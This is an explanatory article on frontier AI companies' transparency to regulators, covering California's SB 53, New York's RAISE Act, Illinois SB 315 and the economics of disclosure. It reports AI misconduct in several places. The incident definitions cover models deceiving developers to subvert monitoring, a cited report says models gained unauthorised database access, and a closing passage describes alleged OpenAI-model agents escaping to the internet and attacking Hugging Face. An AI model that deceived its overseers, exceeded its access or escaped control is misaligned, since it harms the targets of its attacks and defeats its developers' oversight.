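# Transparency of frontier AI companies to regulators

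## What a regulator can and cannot see of a frontier AI company

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They are transparent to regulators to the extent that a public authority can learn what they do and decide, what they know about the dangers of their models, and who controls the companies. Much of what the authorities know comes from documents the companies chose to publish. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now made part of this disclosure compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, justifies the requirement in its findings by stating that although the major developers already publish safety protocols voluntarily, not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

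When a company releases a new model, anyone with an account can question it, look for ways to misuse it, and read the system card, in which the company describes the model's abilities and safety tests. None of this reveals whether the company's engineers are already using a stronger model in-house, which test results the company left out of the system card, whether security staff stopped a break-in, or why managers approved the release despite a worrying result.

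Californian law makes a similar distinction. Under SB 53, a company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. The company doesn't have to publish one for a model that it keeps in-house or lends to an outside evaluator. For internal use, the largest developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services their own summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The office must restrict the summary to staff who need to know.

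The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A company must also report critical safety incidents, but the statute's definition excludes many alarming events. For example, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

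### Institutional transparency and model transparency

Institutional transparency is openness about a company's conduct, decisions, knowledge and owners. It lets a regulator find out who approved a release, which test results that person had seen, and whether the company followed its own frontier AI framework, the written protocol by which it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Model transparency is openness about a model's architecture, training data, training methods and weights. Open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter, are one form of model transparency, but a company can release them without disclosing the training data.

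Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has some institutional transparency but little model transparency. It has published its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and issues system cards with its models. It does not release their weights, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) lists it with Google and Meta among the firms that withhold critical components such as architectures and code. A company that released its weights but published nothing about its tests would be in the opposite position. Researchers could examine the model's internals and still not learn whether the company had found a danger before release.

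A model is explainable if someone can say why it gave a particular output. This depends on the state of the science as well as on what a company is willing to show. Today's language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes their problem-solving as a strange by-product of training a system to predict the next word. Engineers did not write the steps a model follows to reach an output, so they cannot look them up.

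Tran reviews two families of techniques that try to explain a model after the fact. The first replaces the model with a simpler one that behaves similarly but loses much of what the original does. The second scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, but different scoring methods can contradict one another for the same output. A model may also rely on features that no person would choose. In one well-known case, image classifiers mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background.

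Tran concludes from this that even full access to the weights may not reveal why a model produced an output, and that oversight has to move from the model to the institution around it. Tran's precedent is drug regulation, in which authorities built a system of clinical trials, phased approvals and monitoring after sale without demanding a complete account of how each medicine works. Tran calls the opacity of models enduring, which goes further than the evidence, since contradictory scores prove only that present techniques are poor. The comparison also omits that drug authorities specify what a trial must show, whereas a frontier developer in California writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds for a dangerous capability. The regulator there has to learn how the company tests before it can learn much from the results.

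### Public and confidential disclosure

A company can disclose information publicly, where competitors can also see it, or confidentially to an authority that must keep it from competitors and the public. Under the three state laws, frameworks and transparency reports are public, while reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use assessments go to the state in confidence. The California Legislature exempted these confidential reports from the state's Public Records Act.

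Researchers, customers and journalists can read a published document and may spot an error that an official missed. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Illinois statute, one state's rules can have national effects because anyone can read the resulting disclosures. But a company can hardly publish a working method for getting past its own safeguards, and it will not willingly give rivals its trade secrets, which are valuable because they are kept secret. Under the state laws, companies can therefore redact protected passages before publication. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the grounds for secrecy permit, and must keep the full text for five years. An authority that receives the full text in confidence can check more than the public can, but outsiders cannot then verify the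 authority's work.

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have made a redacted safety protocol public and let the state's Attorney General see the full version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no equivalent provision for access to the full version. A company publishes its framework on its website with redactions, and a new state office may consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks. State officials' access to the redacted passages may depend on the rules this office adopts.

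Confidential reports can also stay with the authority that received them. The New York office may share them with other government bodies at its discretion, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform as a secure channel between states. The public receives much less detail. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, California's Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing anonymised annual reports on incidents by 1 January 2027.

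### Information asymmetry

Information asymmetry means that the regulated company knows much more about the risk than the regulator does. A regulator of frontier AI faces two forms of it, which economists call hidden knowledge, such as a test result that a company keeps to itself, and hidden action, such as a safeguard that it promised but never installed.

Companies in every regulated industry know more about their business than the regulator does, but in many industries the regulator can test a company's products without its help. A road safety agency can buy a car from a dealer and crash it into a barrier, and a food inspector can take a tin off the shelf and send it to a laboratory. Both are testing the same product that the public buys. Regulators can only partly do this with frontier AI.

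A company's most capable model may not be on sale. An agency that tested every model on the market would miss one that a company runs only for its own staff. The state laws account for this possibility, since their definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment.

Released models are also hard to test from outside. Members of the public use a model together with whatever the company has added around it. Hadfield and Koh mention filters and system prompts, the generally hidden instructions that a company adds to a user's own. If the model refuses to help with a weapon, an outside tester cannot easily tell whether training removed the ability or a filter blocked the answer, and the company can change the filter the next day. Models also generate their outputs by sampling from probabilities, so the same question may get a different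 answer when it is repeated.

Some of the most serious events would happen where no outside tester is present. Critical safety incidents under the state laws include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most of the evidence would be in the company's own logs.

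New York plans to do its own testing. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a centre for independent testing of frontier systems would open in the state. Its researchers will examine, among other things, whether people can manipulate the systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results, according to *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (CBS News, 2026). The centre could help by checking a company's published claims about a released model. It would need the company's cooperation or a legal right of access to learn about unreleased models, or about what managers knew when they approved a release.

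The company's knowledge of its own models is limited too. Hadfield and Koh compare a developer to an employer who cannot write a complete contract. The developer specifies a reward and the model learns something from it, but the developer cannot be sure what the model is really pursuing. A regulator who relies on the company is therefore relying partly on guesses. The company still knows far more than the regulator, because it can run another test, read the logs or ask the engineer, and the regulator can do none of this alone. Outsiders' one advantage is their number. Users try things that no test team thought of, and all three state laws give the public a channel for reporting critical safety incidents.

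### The laws and the companies they cover

The three American statutes share a core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California enacted its law first, in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which adds a yearly third-party audit of whether the company complies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much broader. It regulates many kinds of AI systems and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which include frontier models.

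| Jurisdiction and law | In force | Companies covered | Body that receives information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations), with more duties for large frontier developers (revenue above $500 million) | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
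| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| European Union, AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement of them since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties where a model poses systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | AI Office of the European Commission |

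The state laws place few direct limits on what a company may build. According to DLA Piper, they focus on transparency and reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that regulation should begin with mandatory transparency because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology.

The threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the total computation used to train a model, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold predates the state laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier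 AI transparency and audit requirements* traces it to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it, so a small laboratory in a group with revenue above that threshold counts as large. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework and submit summaries of internal-use risk. Smaller ones must provide a short transparency report and incident reports.

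Computing power and revenue are rough measures of danger, and the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. The state's Department of Technology must begin yearly reviews of the definitions by 1 January 2027. The thresholds also depend on facts that the company knows best. An outsider can estimate the computing power used in a training run from the hardware and the time it took, but the company has the actual figure, and a private company need not publish its revenue. New York and Illinois partly address this through registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement that names, among other things, its principal owners. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

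New York's registration deadline is 1 January 2027. The state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust has opened the process, and on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). The office has only begun to hire the people who will read the companies' reports. Its first full-time appointment came in September 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

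## The argument that regulation needs transparency first

California, New York and Illinois have all chosen to make frontier developers disclose information while placing few direct limits on what they build. The usual defence of this order is that an authority cannot regulate what it cannot see. Set out in premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. To regulate effectively, an authority must set sensible rules, detect breaches of them and prove those breaches.
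2. Each of these tasks requires certain information about companies' models and conduct.
3. The company alone holds this information.
4. No substitute for the information is good enough.

If this argument is right, other regulation cannot be effective until companies disclose the necessary information to regulators.

### What an authority needs to know

Setting a rule, detecting a breach and proving it require different information. Suppose a rule said that a company must secure the weights of any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons before its staff may use it. Lawmakers would need to know how companies test for this ability and what good security costs, which they could learn from anonymised figures for the whole industry. An inspector would need to know when a particular company ran its test, what the result was and when staff began using the model. A court would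 need records that establish these facts, such as logs and internal messages. None of them would need the weights or the training data, so the argument supports institutional transparency far more than model transparency.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose a similar list of items for models in internal use. The first item, what the models can do, is the only one about the models themselves. The others are how staff use them, which safety measures apply and how the company governs them.

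Governor Gavin Newsom of California requested a study of these questions in September 2024. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argues that a government that knows developers' safety practices can tell whether it needs more rules to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Such a government can also direct its limited enforcement staff to the companies that most need attention, which matters for an office as small as New York's.

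The claim that the company alone holds the information is too strong. Outsiders can test a released model to some extent, and employees and hired evaluators know some of the rest. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers keep to themselves much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and their models' performance in internal tests.

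The claim is close to the truth for models in internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. An authority may therefore lack the facts it needs to show that a company falls under its law, and it has no power to demand those facts until it can show this. The registration duties in New York and Illinois help to solve this problem, whereas California assumes that regulators will on their own identify the companies.

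Companies' knowledge of their own models is limited too, so Bommasani and colleagues want outside evaluators to examine the models as well. Outsiders have more varied backgrounds and don't have to depend on the company for money. An authority that received every document a developer had would still lack some of the knowledge it needs to write good rules.

### What it takes to deter a breach

A simple model from the economics of law enforcement shows how information bears on deterrence. Suppose that breaking a rule is worth g to a company, perhaps because it gets a model to market sooner. The authority detects and proves the breach with probability p, and the company then pays a penalty F. A company that cares only about money will comply if the penalty it expects to pay is larger than the gain:

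pF > g

If a company gains $20 million from a breach and the penalty is $100 million, the chance of being penalized must exceed 20% to deter the company. To impose the penalty, the authority must first notice the breach and then prove it. If it notices half of all breaches, it must prove more than 40% of those it notices.

Higher penalties can make up for poor information, but only to a point. If the authority catches one breach in a hundred, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to deter a breach that gains a company $20 million. Courts may be unwilling to impose a fine a hundred times the size of the gain, and a company cannot pay more than it has.

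New York's penalties are too low for information to make much difference in this example. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. These caps apply when a developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own frontier AI framework. If the Attorney General were certain to catch the $20 million breach, the company would pay $1 million and keep $19 million. A developer at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum penalty for a first violation.

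The Attorney General might treat the conduct as several violations, but the total penalty would not exceed $20 million until the eighth violation. The original act capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the 2026 amendment lowered the caps to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the original caps, a first violation worth $20 million would still have been profitable, while a later one would have been profitable only if the chance of punishment was below two in three.

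The model leaves out what a company loses when customers, investors or staff hear of a violation, which may matter more than the fine for a well-known company. Many breaches are also worth far less than $20 million to the company. A fine capped at $1 million may be enough to make a company post a document on its website, since it saves little by not posting it, but is unlikely to be enough when compliance means delaying a valuable AI model.

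The same calculation applies to the duty to disclose. A company that conceals a reportable incident also commits a breach, and it can weigh the gain against the chance of discovery and the same capped penalty. A disclosure law cannot supply all the information needed to enforce it, so the authority needs a way to check that does not depend on the company's honesty. In this model, deterrence requires both information and a large enough penalty. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines lead AI providers to invest more in safety, but it assumes perfect enforcement and sufficiently large fines, both of which are in doubt here.

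### Why companies may not volunteer what they know

Lawmakers would not need to compel disclosure if companies had enough reason to disclose voluntarily. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a seller who can prove the quality of a product will reveal it even if it is mediocre. Economists call this result unravelling.

Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and customers cannot see them. Customers who hear nothing from a company will assume it has the average score, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing its score. Once these companies have published, the silent ones average 25, so every company above 25 gains by publishing too. This continues until only the worst company is silent, and customers can infer its score from its silence. If frontier AI worked like this, a disclosure law would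 be unnecessary.

The reasoning assumes that everyone knows the company has the information. *Certification Design with Common Values*, an economics paper, cites a 1985 result by Dye that when some sellers do not know the quality of their own goods, sellers who know their goods are bad can stay silent and appear uninformed. Similarly, if a frontier developer publishes no result for a dangerous-capability test, an outsider cannot tell whether the result was alarming or the test was never run.

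Customers must also be suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player chose what information to reveal and another had to act on it. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many of the players receiving it were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Regulators of frontier AI get little such feedback, since they may learn what a silent company was hiding only after something has gone wrong.

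Finally, disclosure must not hurt the company in other ways. The economists Hotz and Xiao show that companies may keep quiet even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can intensify price competition and reduce profits. Frontier developers also worry that warning about a dangerous model shows competitors how good it is. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and started a project to help defenders repair them. OpenAI's chief executive called the way Anthropic presented this "fear-based marketing".

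Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this problem mathematically. A laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability must decide whether to issue a warning. The warning helps defenders prevent an accident that would hurt the laboratory too, but a rival may infer from it that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead has more to lose from this, so it keeps quiet more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18 per cent of the advanced laboratories with such evidence issue a warning, compared with 28 per cent of the others.

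Ding then adds a confidential channel, through which a laboratory can alert defenders without the rival noticing. Reporting rises to 31 per cent among the advanced laboratories and 33 per cent among the others, and the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls from 61 to 8 per cent. About two thirds of the dangerous findings in the example still stay hidden. Ding chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not estimates of how real companies behave.

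The model also gives a reason not to make companies publish everything. In the model, a rival discounts a voluntary warning because it knows that the most advanced laboratories tend to keep quiet. It would have no reason to discount a compulsory public report, and where warnings provoke rivals at all, such a report would always make the rival speed up. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator should hold compulsory, confidential logs of companies' evaluations, which would show what the companies leave out of their public warnings.

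Studies of other markets give little reason to rely on unravelling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews evidence with a focus on healthcare, education and finance, and concludes that unravelling often does not happen. According to *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), makers of healthy foods volunteer nutritional information while makers of unhealthy ones often do not, and AI suppliers can similarly advertise favourable benchmark scores while under-reporting safety risks. A regulator is in one respect weaker than a customer, who can buy elsewhere if a seller's silence seems suspicious. A company that withholds information from a regulator loses nothing unless the regulator has the power to act on its suspicions about the company.

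### Rules that work without disclosure

The claim that no substitute for transparency is good enough has attracted the most serious objections. California's building rules, which Bommasani and colleagues give as an example of successful regulation, limit each step of a staircase to 7.5 inches in height, and anyone can check this with a tape measure, without seeing the architect's correspondence. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, argues that lawmakers can regulate AI in a similar way, through numerical performance standards or existing liability law, even if the models and the companies remain opaque. Some companies might prefer a clear target to a duty to reveal their training data. Musser also wants lawmakers to rely less on disclosure because forcing companies to publish trade secrets may be unconstitutional.

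Musser's example shows how hard it can be to choose the target. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a program that courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The program was more likely to wrongly predict that Black defendants would reoffend than that white defendants would. Computer scientists then proved that no program can satisfy several intuitive measures of fairness at once if the groups' underlying rates of reoffending or rearrest differ, so a numerical standard of fairness was no longer the obvious remedy. Lawmakers turned instead to disclosure about training data, which does not by itself stop discrimination.

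Regulating catastrophic risk also requires someone to decide which test results are too dangerous, and much of the experience with such tests is inside the companies. An inspector needs a model to test as well, and if the model is only used internally, that requires the company's cooperation or a legal right of access. Performance standards therefore reduce what an authority must know about a company's decisions, but the authority still needs access.

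An advantage of liability is that the company does not have to tell the authority anything in advance. If it expects to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to act on what it knows. But a court acts after the harm has occurred, and a company that has contributed to a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the damage.

Claimants also need evidence. Strong independent evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. American tobacco companies confirmed through their own research that smoking was harmful, yet funded public statements stressing uncertainty, as Bommasani and colleagues recount. Lawsuits eventually exposed what the companies knew and led to a settlement in 1998, with payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

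A licensing regime puts the burden of proof on the company, which may not release a model until it has shown that the model is safe enough. The authority does not have to discover the danger itself, and a company that withholds the evidence gets no licence. American pesticide makers already have to submit proprietary data to the Environmental Protection Agency when they apply to register a product. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a milder shift of the burden for systems that make decisions about people, such as job candidates. Suspicious patterns in a system's errors would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company would have to rebut. Because they regard companies as agents of the public who may use secrecy for their own ends, they would not take trade secrecy claims at face value.

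Licensing undermines the idea that disclosure has to come before regulation. A company discloses its evidence because it needs the licence, so the substantive rule and the transparency take effect together. Licensing hardly shows that an authority can regulate without information, since it is a way of getting information. The authority must also be competent to judge the evidence and able to notice a company that never applied.

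Computing power may help with the second problem, since outsiders' estimates of the size of training runs suggest which companies to ask. But two companies that used the same amount may have very different security and may have reacted very differently to a bad test result. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers need less of it than before for a given level of performance, and that recent models have gained much of their ability from extra computation after training, while they run.

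In Tran's precedent, drug regulation, the authorities required trial results even for medicines that nobody could fully explain. The example is therefore an argument only against demanding model transparency, not against transparency in general. It also shows that a rule can create knowledge, since even the manufacturer does not know whether a drug is safe before the trial.

### The evidence dilemma

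Drug law reforms have often followed scandals. Dranove and Jin trace the amendments that Congress passed in 1962 to accounts of thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused severe deformities in some babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Policymakers would like to act on AI before a comparable disaster, but they have limited evidence about which dangers are real and which measures would work. An international panel of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called this the evidence dilemma. Rules made early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities may leave them unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

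Bommasani and colleagues respond to the dilemma by recommending policies that generate evidence, such as disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Governments would rely on the companies' expertise but have others verify the companies' claims. The report gives as a warning the oil industry, which understood a danger for decades while public debate lagged behind. A study for the American Petroleum Institute had linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures by 1968, and ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

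They also argue that transparency about AI would place little burden on companies at this stage. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and disclosure norms are so immature that companies could disclose more with little loss of security or competitive advantage. This is convincing for facts that competitors already know, but less so for new evidence of a dangerous capability. In Ding's model, publishing such evidence can harm the company because rivals can learn from it.

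*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November 2026 follow-up on how California should implement SB 53, calls the law a critical first step and says it should not be the last. It also reports that some risks are no longer hypothetical, because models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. This weakens the case for gathering evidence before doing anything else, at least for cyberattacks.

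Critics worry that lawmakers will stop at transparency and never pass stronger rules. Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that replaces substantive change. California's recent history gives them some support. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and made them liable for catastrophic harm. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, focuses on disclosure. Musser sees this as part of a wider habit among lawmakers of falling back on transparency when they are unsure how to design anything stronger.

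The tobacco case, which Bommasani and colleagues use to argue for transparency, also supports the critics. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required cigarette packs to carry a single line saying that smoking may be hazardous. Tobacco companies had lobbied for this line to avoid stronger warnings, and weak federal rules then overrode bolder efforts by the states. In car safety, by contrast, Congress required disclosure of cars' rollover risk in 2000, and Dranove and Jin credit this with encouraging the minimum standards that followed in 2005.

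Two cases cannot settle which outcome is more likely for AI, but it may matter that rollover figures let anyone compare cars, while every cigarette pack carried the same vague warning. Frontier developers write their own frameworks, so it is hard to compare the frameworks or to derive a common standard from what the developers publish.

Good information does not guarantee good decisions either. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants could delegate tasks to AI systems of varying quality. Those who saw full information about the systems avoided the bad ones, but they delegated only about 58 per cent of their decisions, even though the good systems were right nine times out of ten. Regulators differ from consumers, but they also need the skill and confidence to act on what they learn. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments plan in advance how they will analyse disclosures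 and use them in decisions.

These objections show that transparency need not come before every other kind of rule. Lawmakers can impose liability, licences and measurable standards without waiting for it, and a licence can itself make companies disclose information. But some rules govern what a company does out of sight, such as how it uses an unreleased model or responds to an alarming test result. Lawmakers can pass these rules before transparency is in place, but an authority cannot reliably enforce them without a dependable way to obtain the company's information and check it.

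## What companies must report, when and to whom

California and New York collect most of their information about frontier AI through four documents: the frontier AI framework, the transparency report, the summary of risk from internal use and the incident report. Officials need different kinds of information for different decisions, and the statutes cover some kinds much better than others.

| Kind of information | Decision it helps an authority make | Duty in California and New York |
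|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Whether a company keeps its commitments, and whether the state should set minimum standards | Large frontier developers publish it, review it yearly and publish material changes within 30 days |
| Risk assessments of a model | Whether to question the company or prepare for misuse | Large frontier developers publish summaries at release |
| Critical safety incidents | Whether to send help, warn others or investigate | All frontier developers report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York), and within 24 hours if danger is imminent |
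| Internal use | Whether an unreleased model is already a danger | Large frontier developers send summaries, normally every three months |
| Security | Whether a model needs better protection from thieves and spies | Large frontier developers describe in the framework how they secure unreleased weights |
| Use of AI to build the next model | Whether the technology is about to outrun the rules, and whether people still check the work | No specific duty |

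### Frameworks and transparency reports

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The company must follow its framework and can face a civil penalty if it does not.

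A company can reduce its legal exposure by promising little. For example, it can promise to test "where appropriate", which is almost impossible to violate, instead of promising to run a particular test before each release, which is easy to check. New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, while California's requires a description of how the company "approaches" them. Nobody yet knows how much detail a court would demand.

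OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on the computing thresholds in the law. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, may define catastrophic risk differently, and covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. If only the governance framework counts under the state laws, the states could not penalise OpenAI merely for breaking a commitment in the Preparedness Framework. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents.

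In its transparency report, a frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A company with revenue below $500 million does not have to mention any danger in the report. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. They may put all this in a system card.

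The report is due before or at release, so officials may first read it when the public is already using the model. Neither state law lets them block a release because of what the report contains. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. A regulator that could block a release would need the risk assessments well before the launch.

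### Models that stay inside the company

A company does not have to produce a transparency report on a model it keeps in-house, and neither statute requires it to announce that training has begun or ended. The state learns about such a model mainly from the quarterly summary, which covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the summary's value depends on how often and how thoroughly the company assesses that risk. The company must describe its assessment process in its framework and follow that framework, but it writes the framework itself. Neither statute lists what a summary must contain, so a company might leave out the model's test results or the number of staff who use it.

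In California a company can choose another "reasonable" schedule by informing the state in writing. New York's office and the Illinois agency must agree to a different schedule, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Even on the normal schedule, if a company's staff start using a new model on 6 January and the company sends its summary on 31 March, the state may have no document about the model for 12 weeks. By then the company may have used the model to build a stronger one.

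Smaller frontier developers do not have to file quarterly summaries, so the state might not know about their unreleased models unless one of those models caused a reportable incident. Because the law measures size by revenue, a new laboratory can count as small even if it has raised billions of dollars from investors, as long as it has not started selling anything.

### Incident reports

All three states use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

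- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

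California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives it 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company there cannot gain time by leaving its internal inquiry unfinished. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but the company must report to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, as Latham & Watkins explain. Illinois will also require large frontier developers to publish their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare.

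In all three states, a company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That authority may be the police or a public safety agency, so officials who specialise in AI may hear about the incident later.

On the reporting form in California and New York, a company gives the date of the event, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The company can complete the form quickly and amend it later. The form contains enough information to alert an official, but far less than an investigator would need.

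The penalty clauses in both states apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller companies must also report incidents, but these clauses provide no fine for failing to do so.

California and New York may let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of their own, if the federal government adopts one. New York would still require a copy of every report, but California's statute doesn't require this, so California officials might have to ask the federal government for reports about companies based in their own state.

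### Where the definition falls short

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a company's best model and does no other damage. The company cannot recall the copy, and the thieves may be able to remove its safeguards. In all three states, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only when the stolen copy leads to death or injury, and the company may never learn that its model was involved. An authority could do the most good before that happens, for example by warning likely targets.

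The 24-hour rule doesn't clearly cover a theft of model weights that threatens lives but has not yet harmed anyone. It applies when a company discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk. Read literally, this requires an event that already meets the definition of a critical safety incident, and such a theft does not. The chapter of California's SB 53 that protects employees who report dangers uses a broader definition, which also counts a theft of weights if it damages property. But that definition is used to identify which employees are protected and does not widen the company's own duty to report.

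In July 2026 an actual attack exposed the same weakness. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents allegedly took part over about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the company.

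Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers that a mistake. The law names unsupervised cyberattacks as a source of catastrophic risk, but only above its thresholds for casualties and damage. If an escaped model hurt nobody and did $900 million of damage, below the $1 billion threshold, its developer would have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the definition describes. The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws instead.

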